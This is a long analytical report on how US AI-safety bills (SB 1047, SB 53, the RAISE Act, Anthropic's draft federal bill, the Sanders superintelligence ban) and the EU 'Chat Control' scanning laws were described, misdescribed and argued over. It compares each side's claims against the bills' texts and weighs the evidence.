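The August amendments may have weakened this duty by accident. They added the $10 million figure to the definitions of both a derivative and a covered model. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million no longer counted as either.

### Did the bill cover startups and academics?

In versions of SB 1047 up to May, the threshold had no dollar figure and included any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A small company could eventually have reached that threshold as computing became cheaper and training methods improved.

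The $100 million threshold of 5 June removed most of this problem, but critics kept making the claim. Two weeks later, Midha warned that startups and academics would have to work out whether salaries, data and human feedback counted towards the $100 million. The bill already counted only the cost of computing power, at average market prices. Li wrote in August that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs". They would have had duties as developers only if they trained a model with more than $100 million of computing power, or fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Both were far beyond a beginner's budget.

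Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August contains the most detailed version of this claim, and its errors are mixed with a correct point:

- The firm objected that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Brookings calls this a misreading, but the clause then in force set only a number of operations for fine-tuning and no dollar amount. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, the fine-tuning threshold would have cost about $30 million, and less as prices fell. The Legislature added the $10 million floor afterwards.
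- The firm claimed that the law would apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". That was a mischaracterization. The duties fell on developers, and a person who modified a model became its developer only by fine-tuning it above the threshold.
- The firm counted "at least three existing models" above the fine-tuning threshold. Its examples, including GPT-4, were models that companies had trained from scratch, and the threshold for those was more than three times higher. None of the three had reached it.
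- The firm also complained that the new regulator could change the thresholds without any "guardrails". In fact the regulator had to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and could not touch the $100 million figure.

The letter was right that some startups raise more than $100 million, and such a company would have been covered if it had spent that much on computing for one model. The bill exempted no one because of size or purpose. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, who pointed out that philanthropic groups and coalitions of researchers also train large models. Few of them had close to $100 million to spend on one.

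Many more startups build products on other companies' open models, and they could have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing Llama. Opponents who explained this indirect effect made a reasonable forecast. But someone who read only that "the bill applies to startups" would have thought that a small company needed an auditor.

### How opponents became one another's evidence

By August, opponents of SB 1047 were citing many other opponents. From the New World's *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 Support Update*, a newsletter that claimed the bill was meant to destroy startups, cited the Y Combinator letter, a statement by an industry group called the AI Alliance, and Andreessen Horowitz's campaign site. Chamber of Progress listed Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's opponents, along with trade associations and individual researchers. On 13 August, Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047*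 (2024) presented a week of letters and op-eds as a single movement.

Lovely's *Lies and deception* traces how prominent critics of the bill cited one another. Li repeated the claim about the shutdown rule in her Fortune article without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company. Lofgren, Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and other Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress when she opposed it, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its letter. By Lovely's account, OpenAI's letter contained few arguments about the bill itself.

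The sequence shows who cited whom, but not that Li got her view from her investor, since many open-source developers had been saying the same thing since spring. Lovely also calls the firm's claims "outright lies", which would require evidence that Midha and his colleagues knew they were false. The only evidence is the interview, which shows that Midha knew about part of the June 5 amendments.

One claim in the Congress members' letter seems to have been out of date. They objected that the bill "requires firms to adhere" to voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Until 20 June the bill did require developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's, but after that they only had to "consider" it.

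The supporters' answer was also imprecise. *Setting the Record Straight*, a page on the campaign's website, said that NIST had released guidance on foundation models in July. Wiener had been more accurate with Lofgren, describing the same kind of document as a detailed draft and conceding that NIST had not issued final guidance.

### What supporters got wrong

In his July letter Wiener wrongly insisted that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". The version of 5 June allowed the Attorney General to sue anyone who was violating the law, and a court could issue an injunction over "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The committee's summary of the next version, which was current when Wiener wrote, also included imminent risks. The error mattered because opponents were worried about liability for breaking rules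 before anything had gone wrong.

The August amendments moved the bill closer to Wiener's description. Anthropic, an AI company that had offered its support in return for changes, asked for enforcement to focus on actual or imminent harm. Brookings reports that after the amendments the Attorney General could sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent, which is too narrow a description. The final text tied the main penalty to harm, but ordinary injury or property damage would have been enough, and the separate power to seek an injunction did not depend on harm.

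Wiener also told Lofgren that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". That was true of nearly all of them, but whether the bill applied depended on spending on computing, not company size.

Each side also had polls. In three surveys of Californians in July and August, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found between 59% and 70% in favor of the bill. One of its questions described a law that would require safety tests of advanced AI and hold developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favor and 46% against. Its question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, and startups that might owe tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out bureaucrats' orders. The question also mentioned the argument that companies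 would leave the state.

The institute's wording was closer to the bill's text, although it left out costs and possible effects on open-source AI. The Chamber's question misdescribed the bill, because a small startup without a covered model could not have owed such a fine. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the polls mainly measured reactions to the two descriptions.

### The objections that needed no misreading, and the veto

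Some opponents described the bill correctly. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and others wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Midha made the same argument in his interview. A general-purpose model can help with both a vaccine and a weapon, and the developer often cannot tell which a user has in mind. Supporters answered that only the developer can test a model before millions of people have access to it. This is a disagreement about policy that a closer reading of the bill would not resolve.

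Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden commerce between states, and that federal law already prohibited biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The constitutional argument was at least plausible. Wiener said the duties applied to companies doing business in California, but the bill's definition of a developer did not include that condition. A court would have had to decide whether the condition was implied.

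Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill came from this group of objections. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This is almost the opposite of the claim that the bill would burden startups. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This description was broadly accurate, because a covered model faced the same tests and audits whatever people used it for, although those tests concerned only catastrophic harms.

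Newsom's veto message does not mention jail, proof of safety, open-source AI or the shutdown rule. He rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in solving it. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that his statement announcing the veto named Fei-Fei Li among the experts who would help the state with its next attempt.

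## How were the AI bills after SB 1047 described and attacked?

After Newsom's veto, Fei-Fei Li and other experts began work on recommendations for a new California AI law. Before they had finished, Congress nearly barred states from enforcing such laws. Compared with the fight over SB 1047, the fights that followed were more about how much money a clause put at risk, who was paying for a campaign, and who had written a bill, and less about misread clauses.

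### The ten-year moratorium and the broadband money

The ban on state AI regulation that Marjorie Taylor Greene overlooked went through several versions in six weeks, and people were not always arguing about the same one. The House version, passed on 22 May 2025, would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology, and it did not mention broadband.

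Republicans tied the ban on state laws to broadband funding because of Senate procedure. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions with no real effect on the federal budget. A plain ban would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal program that extends broadband to places without it.

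Opponents warned that states would have to choose between their AI laws and $42 billion in BEAD money. Cruz's side answered that only $500 million of new money was at stake, so a state could keep its laws by turning down its share. Both positions had some basis. The committee first summarized Cruz's proposal as a rule for states collecting BEAD money, which implied that it covered the whole program. Later wording tied the condition to the new $500 million but also affected the rules under which the Commerce Department can take back grants. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a state could therefore lose its original grant too.

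Her reading was disputed but serious. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions meet the reconciliation rules, reportedly asked Cruz to make clear that the $42 billion was safe. Until he did, neither side had grounds to present its figure as settled.

Supporters of the moratorium, including Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, justified it by pointing to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. The count was about right, but it covered almost anything that mentioned AI, including bills on deepfake pornography, software used by state agencies, and committees to study the subject. Most bills also fail to pass. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, and few of those regulated how developers build or test models. The figure was therefore poor evidence that companies faced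 a thousand sets of rules. Supporters had a better argument, that a company selling one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest large state, so even two or three conflicting laws could be a burden.

On 29 June Cruz agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that this condition could undo the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

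The vote margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. It is also weak evidence of whether the broadband claim mattered, because Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to losing power over their own laws, which they would have done whatever happened to the grants.

The threat to existing broadband money returned in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold part of the remaining BEAD funds from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. The White House again cited the 1,000 bills.

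### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom's working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, built SB 53 around that approach. According to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from his office, SB 53 would require large companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill also protected employees who reported serious dangers. It created no new liability for harm caused by AI, so the main fears about SB 1047 applied much less to it.

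Opponents of SB 53 had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would catch startups. In 2025 business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce made the opposite complaint about SB 53, that it concentrated on large developers and left out smaller ones whose models might be just as dangerous. This was a fair description of the bill and close to Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. Other critics, including OpenAI, wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of adding its own.

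In September the Legislature narrowed SB 53 again. It removed a requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

Wiener's office made two claims that need qualifying. It described the law as applying to "the largest AI companies". Most of the requirements do apply only to those companies, but a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish a basic report about the model. The office also announced that the bill was "creating" CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but the bill only set up a group to plan the cluster, and even that depended on funding from the Legislature.

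In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill was tougher than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its fines for a first violation were ten times as high. Critics at Andreessen Horowitz attacked it much as they had attacked SB 1047, and some opponents predicted that companies would stop offering their best models in New York. The sponsors thought this unlikely, given the size of the market.

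Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, got the bill's scope wrong even though his company usually supports AI regulation. He wrote that the bill seemed to allow multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. His claim about fines was a possible reading, since the bill set a maximum fine but no minimum. His claim about smaller companies did not fit the text, because the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Gounardes replied that he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies.

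Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amendments, enacted in 2026, made it similar to SB 53.

| | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 |
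| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a few months, the RAISE Act was a signed law that neither the governor nor its sponsors expected to be enforced as written. A critic who cited the $30 million fine during that time quoted the statute correctly but misdescribed the coming rules. Supporters could make the same mistake in the law's favor. In June 2026 Bores was still telling reporters that he had passed "the strongest AI safety law in the country". The version that passed in 2025 arguably was. The amended law is stricter than SB 53 on reporting deadlines and repeat fines, but it dropped the ban on release, the main provision that had set it apart.

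### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future, a super PAC, had opposed the RAISE Act as first proposed and accepted the amended version, but according to Newsday (2026) it had not forgiven Bores and called his views extreme. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

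Its ads had little to do with the RAISE Act. They mostly attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and linked him to the company's contracts with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores did work there, but he says he left during Trump's first term because of the immigration work, and he answered one ad with a legal demand. The attack was odd for a group funded partly by one of Palantir's founders, but it made sense in the district, which is one of the most Democratic in the country.

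Attacking the bill would probably have been a waste of money. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and research by the firm Blue Rose that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues by importance to voters. A voter who mildly dislikes AI and rarely thinks about it is unlikely to turn against a candidate for regulating it.

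So the ads were not misinformation about a proposed law, even where Bores disputed them. They are relevant here because other legislators could see what had happened to the sponsor of an AI bill. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 1047, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

Spending on the other side makes that signal harder to interpret. Rogelberg puts spending by groups that favor AI safety rules at $19 million for Bores, compared with $8 million from Leading the Future. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support Micah Lasher, the assemblyman who won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Lasher supported a moratorium on new data centers and, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which Bores also supported.

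Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have helped him that much, but $19 million of supportive advertising would also raise a candidate's numbers. Rogelberg also reports that Lasher had been expected to win.

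One misleading claim about who was paying for the race did spread widely. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, called the contest a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and Rogelberg's own article attributed the $27 million in spending to the two companies. Neither company was the only source of money on its side, and OpenAI's link to Leading the Future was through donors such as Brockman. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, one of the groups backing Bores, told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nonprofit organizations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. Leading the Future's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, gave a simpler account, saying that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were sending Bores to Congress.

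### Did Anthropic ask for "50 free kills"?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring about 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. Within four days, several outlets had misreported this as a rule about deaths.

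The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, ended with the condition that the model be "poised to kill more than 50 people". *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* (Walker, 2026) gave the full terms in the article, including the injuries and the $1 billion. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) had the most extreme headline. The full threshold was not hard to fit in. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) also mentioned deaths and serious injuries, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) covered damages and injuries in a one-sentence summary.

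Headlines that mentioned only deaths mischaracterized the draft. A model that threatened to seriously injure 60 people without killing anyone would also have met the threshold, as would one that threatened $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone. The phrase "free kills" was worse, because it presented a limit on when the government can act in advance as permission to kill.

The same number had already appeared in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Newspapers did not call those laws death thresholds. But the state laws use the number to determine which dangers a company has to plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft used it to determine when the government could stop a model, so critics had good reason to examine it more closely.

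The headlines also left out the conditions that mattered most to people who had read the draft. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and argue its own case, independently of an outside evaluator's findings. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that nothing told it to weigh the harm of letting the model continue. (Walker's article, by contrast, suggests that the evaluators would decide whether to halt a model.) Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves.

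Hashim and Calvin both argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. It would have given Commerce a new route to court, but it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Whether dangerous models would be easier or harder to stop overall depends on how likely a state court would be to order such a suspension today, which nobody knows. The claim is a disputed reading of the draft, and Hashim appropriately qualified it with "arguably".

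The substantive criticism had some effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would change the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on preemption, meaning the override of state laws, was "not precise enough", and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. His concession addressed critics who had read the clauses, while the 50-death headlines were about a different part of the draft.

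### Was Bernie Sanders's AI bill written in London?

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a forthcoming bill to ban artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the impression that he had introduced it that day, but he had only released a summary. He and the House sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 September, so people had almost three weeks to argue about it before they could read it.

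The claim about London appeared in that gap, on 14 September, when Sayer Ji posted on X that the bill "was drafted in London" and that its drafter, the campaign group ControlAI, had admitted this to TIME. The next day Bolt (2026) repeated the claim in *Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Wasn't Actually Drafted in the US*, published on Townhall, a conservative news site. The radio station WCBM reposted the article as *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written*.

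Ji credited ControlAI with writing the American bill, but his own thread quoted TIME's description of the group as one that "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, had introduced the British bill around 8 September. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that the group drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the same account.

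Bolt's article contains the same contradiction. Its headline is about where the bill was written, but the text says only that "key elements" reportedly came from London and that ControlAI consulted on the bill through its American arm. A day earlier, the conservative site RedState published *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (Becker, 2026), whose summary more cautiously called the effort "linked to" ControlAI.

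It is still unclear whether ControlAI's consulting meant a few comments on a draft or writing whole paragraphs. Ji noted that both bills combined a national ban, a national authority and a push for an international treaty, as ControlAI's own policy plan does. The similarity is consistent with ControlAI having real influence over the contents, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. Ji seems to have known this, because later in the thread he asked whether ControlAI had provided drafting language, which he would have had no reason to ask if it had already admitted writing the bill.

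The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a March draft from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, carries the label of the Senate Legislative Counsel, the Senate's own drafting office. Senators commonly send outside ideas there to be turned into legal text. This suggests, but does not prove, that the September bill was also written there. If it was, a London group could have shaped its policy while lawyers in Washington wrote its words. It was reasonable to ask Sanders to disclose what ControlAI contributed. But on the evidence Ji and Bolt offered, the claim that the bill was drafted in London was false, although nobody has published a drafting history that would settle the matter completely.

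Townhall had also run a headline on 3 September about Sanders and Casar wanting "20 Years in Prison for AI Innovators". Unlike the prison claim about VPNs, this one was based on a penalty that the sponsors advertised. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office proposed up to 20 years for people who violated or circumvented the bill's bans and pauses, and compared this with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. But 20 years was the maximum, and most people who work on AI would not have been at risk. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covered systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the SB 1047 threshold but still far beyond an ordinary startup's budget.

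The pause would have lasted until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Companies would then have needed the department's approval to build or sell advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

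## Who misdescribed the encryption proposals, and how?

Governments were pressing for access to encrypted messages long before they tried to regulate AI, and officials have made some of the clearest errors in the dispute over that access. The largest case is a pair of European Union laws against child sexual abuse material, which critics call Chat Control. People on both sides regularly attribute facts about one law to the other.

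### Two laws with one nickname

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, each adopt a position, and the three institutions then bargain over a common text in meetings called trilogues.

One of the two laws is a temporary exception to the EU's confidentiality rules. In December 2020 those rules, which already covered phone calls, began to cover messaging apps and webmail, so companies that scanned users' messages for abuse images risked breaking the law. A 2021 regulation, which critics call Chat Control 1.0, allowed companies to scan but did not require it.

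The other is the permanent regulation, known as Chat Control 2.0, that the Commission proposed on 11 May 2022. It would have let authorities issue "detection orders" requiring a particular service to search its users' messages. The draft did not exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company cannot search such messages on its own servers, so it would have to search them on the user's phone before the app encrypted them, which is called client-side scanning.

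Companies scan for known abuse images, new abuse images, and grooming, meaning adults approaching children for sex. Software finds known images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, with a database of confirmed abuse material. For new images, a classifier estimates whether a picture nobody has checked shows abuse. Software detects possible grooming by looking for suspicious patterns in text.

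The March 2026 vote counts in the table below come from two European Parliament notices, *Child sexual abuse online* and *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The date of the Council's final approval comes from the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

| Date | Law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Permanent | Parliament adopts its position: no scanning of encrypted messages, and detection orders only with a judge's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort |
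| 30 October 2025 | Permanent | Denmark, then chairing the Council, drops its plan for mandatory scanning after Germany refuses to support it |
| 26 November 2025 | Permanent | The governments agree a position that keeps only voluntary scanning |
| 11 March 2026 | Temporary | Parliament votes 458–103 to extend the permission to August 2027, with a narrower scope |
| 16 March 2026 | Temporary | Talks with the Council fail |
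| 26 March 2026 | Temporary | Parliament rejects the extension by 311 votes to 228 |
| 3 April 2026 | Temporary | The permission expires |
| 9 July 2026 | Temporary | Parliament lets a revived version through but excludes encrypted messages |
| 23 July 2026 | Temporary | The Council approves it, and it runs until 3 April 2028 |
| 29 September 2026 | Permanent | The sixth trilogue ends without agreement on private chats |

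By July, the headlines alone would have confused readers. After the 26 March vote, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party and the best-known campaigner against both laws, announced the "End of Chat Control". That was true of the temporary permission for less than four months and never true of the permanent regulation. The headline of Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) contained a smaller error, because the old permission had already expired and the July law was a new regulation.

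The July result also doesn't mean that Parliament had changed its mind, because the voting rules were different. In March, a simple majority could reject the proposal. In July it came back at second reading, where the Council's text passes unless an absolute majority of all members rejects it. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) put that majority at 360 votes, so an absent member in effect helped the Council. Opponents fell short of 360 votes for rejection, but the amendment on encryption passed. Stephan Dreyer, a media lawyer, called this route formally lawful but unusual in a statement published in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026).

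### Where the negotiations stand

Negotiators on the permanent regulation provisionally agreed in the first half of 2026 to leave encrypted messages out, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. They still disagree about scanning everything else people send. Parliament wants searches to target particular suspects, be approved in advance by a judge, and look only for known images. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November recorded that at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for all three kinds of material. After the September trilogue, the Council's presidency conceded that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), which cites the Council's note.

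Ireland, which now chairs the Council, considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports this from the cable, along with Ireland's denial that it had contacted those leaders. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next trilogue is due on 8 December.

Both sides lobbied before the meeting. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick deal (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Breyer (2026) publicized a letter against indiscriminate scanning, signed by nearly 600 scientists, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

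### Is the EU banning encryption?

No version of either law would have banned encryption, so the claim is a mischaracterization, but it had a serious argument behind it. Under the 2022 draft, an encrypted service that received a detection order would have had to scan on its users' phones or give up encryption. Supporters answered that client-side scanning leaves the encryption itself intact, which is technically correct. But the company would still learn about any picture the scan flagged, which end-to-end encryption is meant to prevent. It was therefore well-supported to say that the draft would undermine encryption, although its supporters disputed this.

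Critics also got the timing wrong. In the summer of 2025 many posts warned that the EU would begin scanning everyone's chats that October. EU governments had planned an October vote only on their own negotiating position. Parliament, which had taken the opposite view since 2023, would still have had to agree before anything became law.

The claim that the EU was about to force apps to scan encrypted messages became outdated when Denmark withdrew its plan. EFF, which had campaigned against the proposal for years, told its readers that the new text dropped forced scanning and contained strong language protecting encryption. It also asked for an explicit statement that client-side scanning is incompatible with encryption.

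The July law on voluntary scanning comes close to this. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) shows Parliament's amendment, which excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning examines a message before the app encrypts it. Without them, a company could have argued that the message was still unencrypted when scanned.

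This outdated claim may soon become current again. An Irish proposal, in a document leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the permanent rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association said this could let companies choose to use client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. That is one reading of a draft that negotiators may reject within days, and the draft would not revive the 2022 plan because it concerns voluntary scanning. But officials who tell people that encryption is safe should now say which draft they mean.

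### Patrick Breyer's "fact check"

In March 2026, shortly before the vote that let the permission expire, Breyer published *The Battle Over Chat Control*, a long reply to the permission's supporters. It lists four "disinformation narratives", answers each with what he calls facts and evidence, and ends by asking readers to lobby their representatives. He cites leaked cables, police statistics and official reports, which is more than most campaigners do, but some of these sources support him less than he suggests.

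Breyer says that Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok claim scanning is highly precise. He answers that the software is error-prone, citing an open letter in which civil-liberties groups say the Commission's evaluation found error rates of 13 to 20 percent. He adds that only 0.0000027 percent of the messages scanned were illegal.

Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. Suppose a company scans 10 billion messages, of which 270 would be illegal at Breyer's rate. If the software found all 270 and 20 percent of its alarms were wrong, it would also flag about 68 innocent messages. A company could fairly call roughly seven mistakes per billion messages precise, but one alarm in five would still expose someone's lawful pictures to a stranger, and perhaps to the police. Breyer does not explain what the 20 percent measures, and a reader could easily take it as the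 share of innocent messages that the software flags. That reading cannot be right, because it would mean two billion false alarms.

Whether "highly precise" is a fair description also depends on what the software is looking for. It is defensible for matching known images but poor for detecting new images or grooming. Hash matching, which Breyer says produces over 90 percent of reports, compares pictures with confirmed abuse material. But he also cites research showing that offenders can evade PhotoDNA, the standard tool, by adding a border to an image, and that innocent pictures can trigger it. Detecting grooming is much harder. In its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission cited an accuracy of 88 percent for Microsoft's tool, which meant that 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged were innocent. A 2023 study for the European Parliament's research service also cast doubt on the tools for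 detecting new images and grooming.

The July law treats the methods differently. Companies must have a person confirm any new image or suspected grooming before they report it, but the law does not require this for known images. Companies must also publish their numbers of false positives, and the first reports, due in early 2027, should help settle the dispute.

Breyer's strongest-looking number comes from Germany, where the federal police found nearly half of the reports irrelevant to criminal law. Scanning does burden the police with these reports, but only some of them are software errors, because the software can correctly match a picture that is not criminal under German law.

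Law enforcement officials warned that they would be "flying blind" without the permission for companies to scan private messages. This was an exaggeration, because companies could still scan public posts and stored files, users could still report abuse, and judges could still order surveillance of suspects. By Breyer's figures, only 36 percent of reports from US companies came from scanning private messages.

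Losing a third of the reports would still matter. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, made the more careful version of the argument when she expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The months without a legal basis did not test her forecast well because, according to Dreyer, most platforms kept scanning after 3 April and accepted the legal risk. Police did not go blind in the spring of 2026, but this doesn't tell us what would happen if the scanning stopped.

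Breyer exaggerates in the other direction when he says that the flood of reports "does not rescue a single child from ongoing abuse". His evidence is that the Commission found no measurable link between scanning and convictions. That does not prove scanning has no benefit, and a child can be identified without a conviction. The European Parliament and Council wrote into the July law that voluntary scanning plays a "valuable role" in rescuing victims, without giving figures there.

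The supporters blamed Parliament for the failed talks on extending the ePrivacy derogation. Breyer replies that governments deliberately let the talks fail, because a concession might have set a precedent for the permanent regulation. The leaked cables he cites are good evidence that most governments would not compromise on scope. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail* (2026) also reports that the Council backed the Commission's proposal without amendment. But Parliament voted down a text on 26 March, days after Breyer wrote. Each institution preferred to let the derogation lapse rather than accept the other's terms, and which of them deserves the blame is a political judgment.

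Breyer also describes Parliament's position more simply than official sources do. He says that on 11 March it voted to replace mass surveillance with the "targeted monitoring of suspects". Parliament's summary, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, confirms that companies could look for grooming and new images only after a concrete report. It is less clear whether scanning for known images was limited to suspects. In Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*, Birgit Sippel, who led the file for Parliament, described the remaining scope as known, hashed material plus whatever people had flagged. She did not mention a limit to suspects, and without one companies could have kept matching everyone's pictures against the database of known images.

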